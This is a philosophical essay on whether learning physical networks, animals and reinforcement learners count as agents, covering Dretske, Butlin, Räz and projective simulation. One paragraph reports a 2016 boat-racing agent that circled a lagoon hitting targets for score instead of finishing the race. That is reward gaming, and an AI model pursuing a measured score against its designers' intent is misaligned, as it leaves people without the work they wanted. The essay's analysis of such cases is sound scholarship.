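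The network classified flowers that were new to it, so it learned more than an imprint. But people supplied the standard, because somebody had to know the species of the training flowers for the supervisor to turn that knowledge into voltages. Dillavou and colleagues also designed the comparison circuit on every resistor, and a shared clock set when the resistors changed. In the spring network, positions and natural lengths both change to lower the same energy. In the resistor network, the voltages settle to minimise power, while the resistances change to reduce an error that only the supervisor's targets define. Guzman, Martins and colleagues (2024), in *Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks*, showed that training still leaves a physical trace. Measuring how voltages respond to small currents reveals which resistors matter most to the task.

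*Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* (2026) also points out that such a network, if built from ordinary resistors, can only output weighted sums of its inputs. It can't learn, for example, to answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Transistors remove this limit, because the current through them isn't proportional to the voltage. *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025) used a self-adjusting network with 32 nonlinear elements and found a pattern also seen in digital networks, in which the error on new cases can fall, rise and then fall again as a network gets more adjustable parts. *Physical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the same kind of network to learning from rewards.

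The largest networks of this kind exist only in simulation. *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits* (Pandey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a detailed model of a commercial transistor to simulate circuits far larger than the 32-transistor ones built so far. One with 1,247 transistors identified 353 of 360 new handwritten digits, or 98%. Another, with 13,664, learned to predict the next word in simple sentences about quantum mechanics, from a vocabulary of 122 words and punctuation marks. At its most conservative setting, every sentence it generated was grammatical, and 57% did not appear in its training text.

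These circuits rely on a good deal of design. Each transistor adjusts itself by a local comparison, but working out how to nudge the outputs requires comparing all of them at once. For the language task, the circuit received each word as 16 numbers derived from SciBERT, a conventional language model, so some of the circuit's apparent knowledge of words came from SciBERT's training.

Other researchers have studied systems that learn without labelled answers. Guzman, Ciarella and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised and probabilistic learning with Contrastive Local Learning Networks*, simulated a resistor network that learns from unlabelled images of digits. *Self-learning mechanical circuits* (2023) describes elastic networks whose specially constructed springs let them keep adapting to outside forces with no supervisor. These systems come closer to natural induction, but engineers still designed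 their parts to learn. A system can also adjust itself towards a goal that somebody else fixed. Kaluza and Mikhailov (2018), in *Autonomous Learning by Dynamical Systems with Inertial or Delayed Feedbacks*, call learning autonomous when it happens entirely inside the system, although the target in their models is known in advance.

### Dissipative adaptation

The physicist Jeremy England has proposed a more general way in which undesigned matter might come to fit its surroundings, called dissipative adaptation. In *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) consider many particles that an outside force keeps driving, as sunlight drives the Earth's chemistry, and derive a formula for how likely the particles are to end up in one state rather than another. All else being equal, they are more likely to reach a state if getting there reliably absorbs work from the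 outside force and gives it off as heat.

Work done by an external force can carry particles over an energy barrier that they could not otherwise cross. Once the energy has escaped as heat, they are unlikely to go back. Over time, the matter accumulates changes that depended on absorbing energy from that particular force, so its structure carries information about the force. The argument does not depend on reproduction or selection.

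But "all else being equal" is a major qualification, because the formula also depends on how many arrangements of particles make up each state and how high the barriers between states are, and either can outweigh the effect of heat. Absorbing energy also doesn't have to benefit anything. A wine glass that shatters at a singer's note has absorbed work from the sound and changed irreversibly. Dissipative adaptation may explain why driven matter carries traces of what drove it, but these traces are closer to an imprint than to learning. Buckley and colleagues' requirement that a system improve with experience is harder to meet than simply carrying such traces.

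### How much did the researchers put in?

The spring network meets most of the working definition of learning. The arrangements it has visited cause lasting changes in its springs, and two copies with different pasts would settle differently after the same shock. In the first scenario, however, the network learns only about itself, because the shocks are random and carry no information about the problem, which lies entirely in its own springs. Lövdén and colleagues' definition, which requires information from the environment, would exclude this case. It would include the second scenario if we count the problem springs as the environment.

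No one designed ordinary springs to solve optimisation problems, but the researchers chose the conditions under which these springs do so. The shocks must be rare enough that the masses spend most of their time settled, but frequent enough that the network visits a representative range of arrangements. If the springs creep too fast, they preserve the first arrangement the network settles into. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that suitable conditions are common, but they point out that natural selection has demanding conditions too.

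They also grant that success depends on a fit between the network and the problem. Each spring relates two masses, and all the problems they tested consist of constraints between pairs, so good solutions share correlations that the springs can pick up. They say it is easy to construct problems that natural induction cannot solve. This doesn't mean that the researchers put the solutions in, because a bias narrows the possibilities without determining the answer, as with the learner that could consult only one digit. Natural selection also needs a bias. If a small change to an organism made its fitness completely unpredictable, past success would not help locate better variants.

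In the first scenario, the learning springs automatically fit the problem because they are also the springs that define it. In the others, the researchers ensured the fit by connecting both sets of springs to the same masses. A natural network adapting to an independent environment might not fit it, particularly if some relevant features of that environment did not affect the network. Buckley and colleagues have not yet tested problems with hidden parts.

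### Is low energy good for anything?

The energy function is a physical quantity that determines how the masses move, but the researchers chose to treat the original springs as a problem and low energy as a solution to it. In the first scenario, the original natural lengths disappear as the springs creep, and only the researchers' copy preserves the standard by which the network improved. Without that copy, the network would behave exactly as before, but nothing in it would show that its arrangement was a good one. The second scenario avoids this difficulty because the springs that define the problem remain.

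Even there, it is hard to see why low energy would be good for the network, since a stretched spring isn't failing at anything. In other systems, low energy is plainly bad. A bridge has less gravitational energy after it collapses, and an organism that comes to equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. An ecological community might reduce its internal conflicts by losing half its species.

Buckley and colleagues leave survival and reproduction out of their measure of adaptation because they see these as part of Darwin's explanation of adaptation, not part of what needs explaining. That is reasonable if the question is whether selection is the only source of well-organised structure. But leaving them out also removes the most obvious reason for calling a structure good for the system that has it.

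A small change to the model would supply such a reason. If springs snapped under too much strain, a network that learned to find low-energy arrangements would hold together longer than one that didn't. Low energy would then help preserve the network that produced it, and some philosophers derive norms from roughly this kind of self-maintenance. In the published model the springs never break, so the network lasts just as long whether or not it learns.

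## Is learning what makes behaviour a system's own?

Unlike the spring network, which doesn't benefit from low energy, a rat benefits from food, and a trained rat has a history of pressing levers to get it. Some philosophers think such a history makes behaviour a system's own. Fred Dretske developed the best-known version of this idea in the 1980s and 1990s. He held that a system acts only if it has learned to.

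### Dretske's conditions

Dretske took action to be behaviour controlled by thought, so he had to explain thought in terms of simpler things that aren't themselves thought. *Robot Intentionality III*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, reproduces a passage in which he adds that the explanation can't include anyone's interpretations, not even an outside observer's.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out Dretske's account as three conditions. An output of type B is an action if:

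1. Some internal state of the system, R, is correlated with a feature of its environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in state R.
3. It learns this partly because R is correlated with E.

Take a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a particular state whenever a red pellet is in view, but at first this state has no special effect on what the bird does. The bird pecks at various things, the red pellets taste good, and a connection forms between the visual state and pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking would seldom have led to a good taste and no connection would have formed. Dretske concludes that the state now represents red pellets, and that a bird in this state believes, in a simple way, that one is in front of it.

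The third condition addresses the problem that meaning seems to play no part in causing behaviour. A vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight, not to its value. Nerve signals likewise seem to move the bird's beak because of their electrical properties, whatever they mean. To solve this, Dretske distinguishes triggering causes, which set a process off, from structuring causes, which explain why one thing sets off another. His example in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004) is a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are why it has that effect.

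*Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich 1989) describes a garage door that opens on a hot day. The triggering cause is the heat, which bends a metal strip in a thermostat and closes a circuit. A separate question is why the thermostat was connected to the door. Someone may have wanted to cool the house, let the dog out in warm weather, or play a joke. In the bird, the visual state is connected to pecking because it accompanied red pellets when pecking was rewarded. What the state indicates therefore helps explain what the bird does, even though only nerve signals trigger the behaviour.

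It is harder to say what such a state represents. Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, imagines a dog, Fido, whose owner beats him when drunk. Fido learns to hide in the basement when he hears his drunken owner fumbling with the door lock. The state that sends Fido downstairs correlates with the sound, the owner's drunkenness and the coming beating, and Stich sees no way to decide which of these it represents. If the owner comes home sober and fumbles because his hands are cold, it is unclear whether Fido has made a mistake. This is a serious problem for a theory of belief, and Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account suits animal conditioning better than human thought. The problem matters less for minimal agency, since Fido hides because of what happened to him after that sound, however we describe his belief.

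### Thermostats, flowers and artificial intelligence

A thermostat meets the first condition, since the bend of its strip is correlated with temperature. The correlation even explains the wiring, but only because a person knew about it and connected the wires accordingly, not because the thermostat learned anything.

The scarlet gilia, a North American wildflower, changes colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must track the season. Botanists say it does this to attract pollinators. *Normativity without Artifice* (Bauer 2007) quotes Dretske's objection that the plant would change colour whether or not the change attracted any. By contrast, a bird that eats red pellets would stop eating them if they began to taste foul.

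In *Can intelligence be artificial?*, Dretske (1993) argued that there can be no genuine artificial intelligence, because genuine intelligence has to come from learning and whatever a system has learned is not artificial. Butlin finds this surprising, because Dretske had earlier discussed learning in artificial neural networks. Dretske's conclusion rules out building a machine with thoughts already in it, but engineers can still build a machine that learns, and Dretske elsewhere allowed that an artefact could acquire thoughts by learning.

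### Why not evolution or design?

In *Ways of Establishing Harmony*, Dennett (1991) objected that evolution or design might connect a state to behaviour just as well as learning does, an objection Butlin treats as important. Suppose a bird hatches with a taste for red pellets because its ancestors lived longer by eating them. The same visual state causes the same pecking because of the same correlation as in a bird that learned to peck them, but the connection took thousands of years to form instead of an afternoon. Similarly, a cuckoo chick pushes the other eggs out of the nest soon after hatching. This looks purposeful, but on Dretske's account the chick isn't acting, because it hasn't learned the behaviour.

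Butlin considers it unsatisfying to reply that plants and thermostats would count as agents without the learning requirement. That reply can only persuade people who are already sure that neither is an agent. He adds that an agent should perhaps be autonomous in Russell and Norvig's sense. The cuckoo chick is not autonomous in this sense because, like their dung beetle, it can't correct what evolution built in.

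A better reply uses an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every child in a certain class can read, because the school admits only children who can. The admissions test explains why the class consists of readers, but not why Sam, one of the pupils, can read, which is due to Sam's lessons. Natural selection may likewise explain why the surviving plants are ones that change colour, without explaining why this plant does. Karen Neander, another philosopher, objected that selection also helps to create plants with several useful mutations, because spreading one mutation makes the next more likely to arise in a plant that already has the first. But even if she is right, the plant was shaped by events that happened to its ancestors, whereas events in the bird's own life shaped its pecking.

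Design raises a further problem for Dretske's recipe, because the designer's beliefs would be one of the ingredients. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) suggests a compromise. A system can have an internal state from the start that comes to represent something later, so engineers could build in states that are bound to acquire particular meanings once the machine interacts with the world. For example, a robot might leave the factory with a sensor state already linked to braking. If the robot keeps the link only because braking in that state prevents collisions, then experience explains why the link is still there, though not how it began. The same would be true of most inborn behaviour that animals refine through practice.

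### Functions from history

Dennett's objection fits the selected-effects theory of biological function, a widely held view that a trait's function is whatever effect led selection to keep it. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because selection kept hearts for their pumping. A heart too deformed ever to pump is still a defective heart, because the norm for hearts comes from the selective history of its predecessors.

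Ruth Millikan extended the idea to entirely new things. A chameleon on an unfamiliar background may take on a pattern of colours that no chameleon has had before. The pattern's function is still to match the background, because natural selection kept the colour-changing mechanism for making such matches. A newly learned habit can likewise get a function from the animal's evolved capacity to learn.

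The theory needs limits, because some things persist through their effects without having a function. A gas leak may last because the gas knocks out anyone who tries to fix it, but knocking people out is not the leak's function. Butlin describes how Nicholas Shea excludes such cases by listing the processes that can create functions. These include natural selection and learning from feedback, because both build complex systems that reliably bring about certain outcomes.

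Some philosophers doubt that history creates any real norms. Bauer quotes William James, who wrote in 1890 that we treat survival as "a sort of actual should-be", although the physical world is indifferent to it. Some lineages die out and others don't, and Bauer asks why this should mean the extinct ones fell short of a standard. Millikan answers that she is defining "function" for use in theories, not analysing what people ordinarily mean by purpose. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it doesn't show that a function matters to the thing that has it. Functions are also not enough for agency, because a heart has a function and isn't an agent.

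### Swampman

If history is essential, two physically identical beings could differ in whether they act. Donald Davidson described such a case in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree's matter rearranges into an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that Swampman's words mean anything or that he recognises the friends, since he has never met them.

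On Dretske's account, Swampman isn't an agent when he walks out of the swamp. Many people find this absurd, because he would step around a puddle exactly as Davidson would, and a physiologist would find nothing missing. The selected-effects theory has the equally odd result that a leaky valve in Swampman's heart would not be a malfunction. Such results lead some philosophers to look for norms in how a system maintains itself instead of in its past.

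Butlin accepts that Swampman is not immediately an agent. One defence of this view is that origins matter elsewhere too. Dretske pointed out that nobody can make a genuine 100-dollar bill in a basement, even if it looks perfect. But the comparison is weak, because a banknote is genuine by a social convention about who may print it, while agency is supposed to explain what a system does. It is more helpful to ask what we want to explain. Swampman's lack of a past makes no difference to predicting his next step, but it does matter if we want to know why he is organised to avoid puddles. Davidson is organised that way partly because he spent years getting wet, whereas the only explanation for Swampman's organisation is the lightning that created him.

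Swampman will also soon start to learn, and on this view that will make him an agent. In practice, the problem seldom arises for machines. When a company runs thousands of copies of a trained network, each copy has its weights because of the original's training, so each has a history. A real machine counterpart of Swampman would be a network with randomly generated weights that happened to match those of a trained network.

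### Does gradient descent select for anyone?

Training a network preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and alters those that don't, so Butlin counts it among the processes that can create norms. Justin Garson, who helped develop the selected-effects theory, has a stricter requirement for selection: some items in a population must reproduce or persist at a higher rate than others. Gradient descent usually doesn't meet it, because it corrects a single set of weights rather than acting on a population. But it is still learning from feedback, which is enough for Shea.

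The parts of a trained network can therefore have functions, including ones that no engineer assigned. A group of units may detect pandas' ears because doing so reduced the loss, even if nobody knows the units exist. A thermostat's parts, by contrast, have functions that a designer intended.

The functions that training gives a network's parts need not serve the network. Breeders have selected meat chickens for such rapid growth that many have trouble walking. Rapid growth explains why these chickens exist, but it benefits the breeders. Natural selection can also work against the individual. The male redback spider somersaults onto the female's fangs while mating, because males that are eaten tend to father more offspring. Selection and training both explain why a system is built as it is and give its parts a standard to meet, but meeting that standard may not be good for the system.

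### Why an image classifier is not an agent

Butlin mainly objects that Dretske's conditions for action are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network trained by supervised learning, sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and because of that correlation the network learns to answer "panda" when the pattern occurs. By Dretske's conditions, answering "panda" is an action. But AlexNet performs a function, as a heart does, and doesn't seem to pursue anything.

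Butlin traces the difference to the consequences of outputs. AlexNet's answers don't affect which photograph it sees next, so it doesn't need to learn what they lead to. A reinforcement learning system changes its situation by acting, and must learn to reach situations from which it can get more reward. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent only if it learned to produce its outputs through a process sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning what they contribute to later success.

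Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows how this works. A robot starts outside a closed door with a charger behind it. Opening the door brings no reward. Driving to the charger then brings a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Q(s, a) is the robot's estimate of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, the robot calculates an error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

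R is the reward it has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The robot then adds the error, multiplied by a learning rate, to its old estimate. If γ is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0, the first three passes go as follows:

| Pass | New value of opening the door | New value of driving to the charger |
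|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (10 − 0) = 5 |
| 2 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0) = 2.25 | 5 + 0.5 × (10 − 5) = 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 7.5 − 2.25) = 4.5 | 7.5 + 0.5 × (10 − 7.5) = 8.75 |

With more passes, the values approach 9 and 10. Opening the door gained its value from what it led to, without anyone telling the robot that it was correct. If the robot could instead end the episode at once by taking a reward of 3 outside the door, after three passes through the door it would rate opening the door more highly than taking that reward. Butlin's example of a real system that learned this way is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games as well as people do.

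Butlin's distinction depends heavily on γ. If γ were 0, opening the door would keep a value of 0 however often the robot reached the charger. The robot would then consider only immediate rewards, like a gambler working out which of several slot machines pays best. Butlin denies that systems built for such slot-machine problems are generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next. But the bird's task looks rather like a slot-machine problem too, since each reward takes a single peck. Butlin can answer that the bird's way of learning also copes with sequences, such as turning over a leaf to find a pellet. On that answer, the bird's pecking is an action partly because of what its learning could do on other occasions.

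The mimic is another awkward case. Engineers could record what a trained reinforcement learner does in every situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to copy it. The two would behave identically, but Butlin counts only the first as an agent. Instrumental value shaped the mimic too, but only through its training data, since its own learning rewarded only matching the record. This view is consistent but hard to square with human imitation. A child who copies an adult opening a jar seems to be acting even the first time. Butlin could say that the child, unlike the mimic, copies in order to get something, such as the biscuits in the jar.

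Engineers often freeze a reinforcement learner after training, so that it stops learning. Butlin still counts it as an agent, because its outputs come from the right kind of process, and holds that systems become agents gradually as learning explains more of what they do. Counting a frozen learner as an agent departs from Dretske's contrast between the gilia flower and the bird, because a frozen robot would keep opening the door after someone had removed the charger, just as the flower would keep changing colour without pollinators.

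### Looking ahead

Some reinforcement learners also learn a model of their environment, which predicts what each action will lead to, and search through possible sequences of actions before choosing one. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that such systems can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

Suppose the charger breaks, and someone places the robot next to it a few times, so it finds out that driving there now brings nothing. If the robot uses plain Q-learning, it will still value opening the door at about 9 when it is next outside, and it will keep opening the door until further attempts lower the estimate. If it searches ahead with a model, it can work out immediately that the door no longer leads to a reward. Psychologists test rats in a similar way. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing by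 pairing it with illness away from the lever. Many rats then press less, even though pressing has not yet brought them any of the food they now dislike. Very heavily trained rats often keep pressing out of habit.

The searching robot's behaviour depends on what it predicts and on how it values the outcome. Everyday explanations of behaviour have the same two parts, as when someone goes to the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes there is one in the fridge. The robot can't ask whether charging is a good reason to act, as a person could, but that need not rule out agency. Rats presumably can't ask such questions either, and Butlin assumes that agency comes in several forms.

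A harder objection is that learning may be unnecessary. Suppose two robots have the same map and the same search procedure, but one learned its map and the other was given it by a programmer. Both open a door because they predict that it leads to a charger. Butlin (2022) denies that the second robot is an agent, since planning with a supplied model involves no learning. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead holds that the essential property is the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways. If so, Swampman could be an agent from his first step. Butlin had earlier objected that accounts based on reasoning in the moment can't easily separate AlexNet from DQN, since neither reasons much before producing an output. Someone who cares most about foresight could accept that DQN isn't an agent.

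### Who wrote the reward?

Even if a reinforcement learner discovers for itself how to get a reward, a programmer decided what the reward would be. Dennett imagined a similar case, in which someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century builds a robot to protect his sleeping body until then. The robot has to make its own plans over the centuries, and may take up projects that its owner would have hated. Dennett argued that if the robot's goals are only borrowed from its owner, then ours are only borrowed from our genes, because natural selection built our bodies to preserve those genes.

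The story shows that a goal can be a system's own even if it came from outside. But genes don't want anything, so we haven't literally borrowed a purpose from them, whereas a programmer does have purposes. What the system learns to pursue can differ from what the programmer wants. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. Its designers wanted it to race, but instead of finishing, the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting targets that kept reappearing, and scored more than human players usually did. By Butlin's account, the program's goal was the score, so it was succeeding by a different standard from the one its designers had in mind, though they had chosen the score as the reward.

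Behaviour can be fully a learner's own even when someone else sets the reward for it. A handler who trains a dog to find truffles decides what earns a treat, but we still say that the dog is searching for its own ends, because it liked treats before the training began. The programmer of a reinforcement learner decides both what earns the reward and what counts as a reward. If the programmer reverses the sign of the score, a game-playing program will learn to lose as readily as it learned to win, without being harmed, whereas a dog whose liking for food was reversed would starve.

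## Can designers hand control to the systems they build?

Dretske held that learning makes behaviour a system's own. If he is right, it matters how much the system works out for itself after a programmer sets the reward. The physicists Hans Briegel and Gemma De las Cuevas devised a model called projective simulation that is simple enough for us to trace, connection by connection, what the programmer determines and what the system does.

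### A memory that can run without acting

Briegel (2011), in *On machine creativity and the notion of free will*, asks how anything could act freely if physical law governs every part of its body. Briegel suggests that we hesitate to ascribe free will to a computer because a program determines its next step. Adding random numbers doesn't help, since the machine then becomes "the slave of a random program". Briegel's solution is to put the randomness in memory. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, a stimulus leads straight to a movement, even after learning has changed the reflex. People and some other animals can recall something without moving, so they can try out variations before they act.

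Briegel and De las Cuevas (2011), in *Projective simulation for artificial intelligence*, describe such a memory as a network of "clips", short fragments of remembered perceptions and actions. The agent works in cycles:

1. A perception, such as the sight of an arrow, activates the clip that represents it.
2. This clip activates a neighbouring clip, which may activate another, and so on. Chance decides each step, but stronger connections have a higher probability. Mathematicians call such a path a random walk.
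3. When the walk reaches a clip that represents an action, the agent usually carries out that action.
4. If the action earns a reward, the connections that led to it become stronger.

The network can also create clips of things that never happened. Suppose a robot has learned to move up and to move right, and a certain signal often activates the clips for both moves. The network can merge them into a clip of a diagonal move, which the robot has never made. If the robot tries the move and earns a reward, the connections to the new clip grow stronger. Nobody scripted the diagonal move, although the designers supplied two motors that can produce it and a rule for merging clips.

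### The invasion game

Briegel and De las Cuevas illustrate learning with a game in which an attacker tries to get through a row of doors and a defender tries to block the way. The attacker shows an arrow and then goes to the next door on the left or right. The defender earns a reward if it moves to the same door. At first, neither arrow means anything to the defender.

There are two arrows and two moves, so the defender has four connections. Each has a strength h, which starts at 1. The probability of a move is its share of the total strength for that arrow:

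p(move right, given →) = h(→, right) / [h(→, right) + h(→, left)]

A successful move adds the reward, 1, to the strength of the connection that produced it. Without forgetting, an unsuccessful move changes nothing. If the attacker's arrows point where it is going, the defender learns as follows:

| Rewards so far for moving right at → | Strength of "right" | Strength of "left" | Probability of moving right |
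|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 98 | 99 | 1 | 99/100 |

Suppose the attacker now starts pointing the wrong way. After 98 rewards, the defender will make the correct move only once in every 100 appearances of this arrow, on average, and until it does, nothing in its memory changes. Briegel and De las Cuevas therefore let the agent forget. After each round, every strength moves a fraction γ of the way back towards 1:

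new h = h − γ(h − 1) + reward, if this connection has just earned one

If γ is 0.02, a strength of 99 falls to about 97 after one round without reward. A defender that forgets faster also recovers faster from a reversal, but it never becomes quite as reliable as one that forgets more slowly.

The defender can also reconsider before it moves. Each connection carries a tag that records whether it last led to a reward. If the walk arrives at a move with an unfavourable tag, the defender can start the walk again. If it can restart once, a defender that has earned a single reward makes the correct move with probability 2/3 + (1/3 × 2/3) = 8/9, instead of 2/3. Reconsidering speeds up learning as long as the defender finishes before the attacker arrives.

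### Räz on owning a mechanism

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, uses this model to argue that nothing can be an agent without learning. An agent must control its actions, and for that the mechanism that produces them must be its own. Räz holds that an agent can make such a mechanism its own only by acquiring it through learning. On this view, people become agents only after birth, by finding out how the world responds to what they do.

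In the invasion game, the designers give up control to the defender as it learns. In the first round, they have fixed everything except the outcome of a random draw, so Räz doesn't count the defender's move as an action. After many rounds, the defender's connection strengths reflect what happened when it moved one way or the other. The designers didn't choose these strengths and they aren't random, so Räz considers them up to the defender and counts its later moves as very rudimentary actions.

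Räz compares this defender with two that cannot learn. A hard-wired defender that always follows the arrow plays perfectly from the start, and a random one succeeds half the time. Neither acquired its own mechanism, so neither is an agent. When the arrows reverse, the hard-wired defender's success rate drops to zero and stays there. The success rate of one version of the learning defender fell from above 90% to below 10%, then recovered.

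A defender that repeats a move after success and switches after failure is harder to rule out as an agent. When the meanings of the arrows reverse, it makes at most one mistake per arrow, so it recovers much faster than the projective simulation defender. Räz denies that it is an agent because its designers specified how it reacts to every possible history. But the designers of projective simulation did this too, since their formulas determine the probability of each move after any sequence of arrows, moves and rewards. Räz requires the function that produces the output to change with experience. Whether the function changes depends on whether we count the strengths as part of it or as data it uses, and that choice can be arbitrary, as in networks that learn with fixed weights.

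The two defenders do differ in how much of their past they use. The switching defender always makes the move that would have been correct when it last saw the same arrow, so it succeeds when the previous and current signals are both honest or both lies. If the attacker lies at random one time in ten, this happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A projective simulation defender without forgetting accumulates evidence from many rounds and gradually approaches 90%. This is a good reason to call the second defender a better learner, but it doesn't show that only one of them owns its mechanism.

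Räz also argues that learning becomes a practical necessity in complicated environments. In one test, an agent must find its way through a maze of 54 squares and gets a reward only at the goal. Designers can't store a route for every possible maze, because each square may or may not be a wall, which allows 2⁵⁴ layouts, about 18 million billion. As in chess, the agent must also work out which moves deserve credit for the final reward. In projective simulation, each connection "glows" when the agent uses it, and the glow fades with each step. If it fades by 7% per step, a move made ten steps before the last one gets about half as much credit as the last when the agent reaches the goal. With this mechanism, the agent reduced its average number of moves from several hundred to about 15, close to the minimum of 14.

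Nobody gave the agent this route. The maze also requires the sensitivity to later consequences that Butlin considers essential to agency. The invasion game doesn't, because every reward there is immediate. But instead of storing every route or relying on trial and error, a programmer could write a general procedure for exploring a maze and calculating the shortest path. A robot using it would still have to learn where the walls were.

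### What the designers keep

Even after thousands of rounds, the designers determine much of the defender's behavior. They wrote the learning rule, which specifies how much a reward strengthens a connection and how quickly the defender forgets. They also defined the reward and limited the defender to two moves, so it will never learn to lock a door or bargain with the attacker.

Räz accepts that designers still choose the learning rule and the layout of the network, but looks for ways to give the agent more control. In one variation, arrows point in four directions and every arrow has a colour the agent has never seen. A basic agent treats each arrow as new and chooses correctly only a quarter of the time. An improved agent adds clips for categories such as "left-pointing, of any colour" and learns that only direction matters, but its designers told it to consider colour and direction. *How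 a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (2019) describes projective simulation agents that go further and identify abstract variables themselves, which helps them apply what they know to new experiences.

Each of these improvements needs another rule, for adding clips or for finding variables, and the designers write that rule too. They can therefore never hand over complete control. But we can't require complete control for agency, because people don't choose the rules by which their brains learn either.

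Control over the reward matters more than control over the learning rule, because whoever controls the reward can choose, and later change, what the system learns under that rule.

### Does agency need real chance?

Briegel has also worked with the philosopher Thomas Müller on an old dilemma about agency. If the world is deterministic, everything an agent does follows from events before its birth, so nothing seems to be up to the agent. If the world is not deterministic, the agent's actions seem partly a matter of luck, which isn't up to the agent either. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen illustrated the second problem by imagining that God returns the world to the same state many times and lets it run again. If a defender moves right in three quarters of these replays, the defender's actual move looks like the result of a weighted coin toss.

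According to Räz, Briegel and Müller answer that the defender's output comes from a memory shaped by its own learning history. The probability of three quarters reflects which moves succeeded, so it is not arbitrary. The random steps also take place inside that memory rather than acting on the defender from outside. Briegel and Müller conclude that we can attribute the move to the defender even though nothing guaranteed it.

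*A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* (Müller and Briegel, 2018) defends the view that free agency can exist in a world with real chance, against the claim that chance rules out agency. *Projective Simulation in Action* (Briegel and Müller, 2025) goes further and describes indeterminism as a key resource for agency in general. *Can a quantum system have agency?* (Schmidtke, 2025) reports that Briegel and Müller regard quantum indeterminism as key to genuine agency.

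Projective simulation itself gives little support to this stronger claim. An ordinary computer can run the model with a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates a sequence that only looks random. Suppose one defender uses such a generator, another uses a quantum device, and both sources happen to produce the same numbers. Facing the same attackers, the two defenders would make the same moves, earn the same rewards and end up with the same memories, so it is hard to see why only the quantum defender would be an agent.

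Briegel and Müller can reply that the pseudo-random defender never had a real alternative, since everything it would do was settled before anyone built it. That is true if the rest of its world is also deterministic. The quantum defender does have real alternatives, but it has no more control over which of them occurs. Physicists also disagree about whether quantum mechanics involves real chance, and on the many-worlds interpretation, for example, the underlying laws are deterministic. It would be odd if they had to settle that dispute before we could say that a dog acts when it fetches a stick.

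Daniel Dennett argued in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that designers can hand over control even in a deterministic world. In Räz's summary, artificial agents gradually acquire their own reasons for acting by learning, and control passes from their designers to them. Determinism implies that something earlier settled what the system would do, but that need not have been the designers. They may have had no idea what kind of attacker their defender would meet, and a different attacker would have produced different connection strengths. This is true whether or not the random numbers are truly random. For minimal agency, Dennett's view seems more convincing, though human free will may require more.

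### Engineered histories

If designers choose a system's experiences as well as its learning rule, it is less clear that they have handed over any control. Philosophers of free will discuss a similar problem using manipulation cases, in which someone secretly arranges another person's character or choices.

Some of these cases suggest that an agent's history matters. Alfred Mele imagined two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann has become devoted to her work over many years, while Beth is more easy-going. Their dean hires brainwashers who, overnight, give Beth values just like Ann's. Both then work equally hard for the same reasons, but Mele holds that only Ann is autonomous with respect to these values. Räz could say that Ann acquired her own motives, whereas someone installed Beth's.

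Derk Pereboom's best-known example is more troublesome for Räz. A man called Plum commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first version, neuroscientists directly manipulate his brain. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, his family and community rigorously trained him to do so, and in the fourth he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no difference between neighbouring versions that would make Plum responsible in one but not the other, so he concludes that Plum is responsible in none. In the third version, Plum has a learning history, but other people engineered it.

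Suppose a trainer wants the defender to run left whenever it sees a right arrow. She shows it that arrow and rewards it only for moving left, until the strengths are 99 for left and 1 for right. Her colleague takes an identical new defender and types in 99 and 1. By Räz's standard, the trained defender owns this part of its mechanism and the programmed one doesn't. Yet the two now behave identically, and both designers got exactly what they wanted, so learning has not taken any control away from the trainer.

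Real randomness would not have helped the defender against her. The system's early moves are unpredictable, but if it doesn't forget, its probability of making the rewarded move approaches 1 whatever happens in the first few rounds, so she only has to wait.

A system can gain control even if its designers can predict what it will learn. Räz might disagree, since Räz mentions the predictable outcome of the basic defender's learning as one reason to doubt that it is an agent. But if control required unpredictability, designers could make a system less of an agent just by getting better at predicting it. A child does its own walking even though its parents could predict that it would learn to walk.

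The word "control" conflates two questions, whether the system acts and whether someone else still directs what it does. Manipulation cases are mainly about moral responsibility, and most people would agree that Plum acts when he commits the murder, even if his upbringing excuses him. The truffle dog also acts, although its handler arranged its training. A system with an engineered history can therefore still have minimal agency, but such a history also shows that designers don't necessarily lose control when a system learns.

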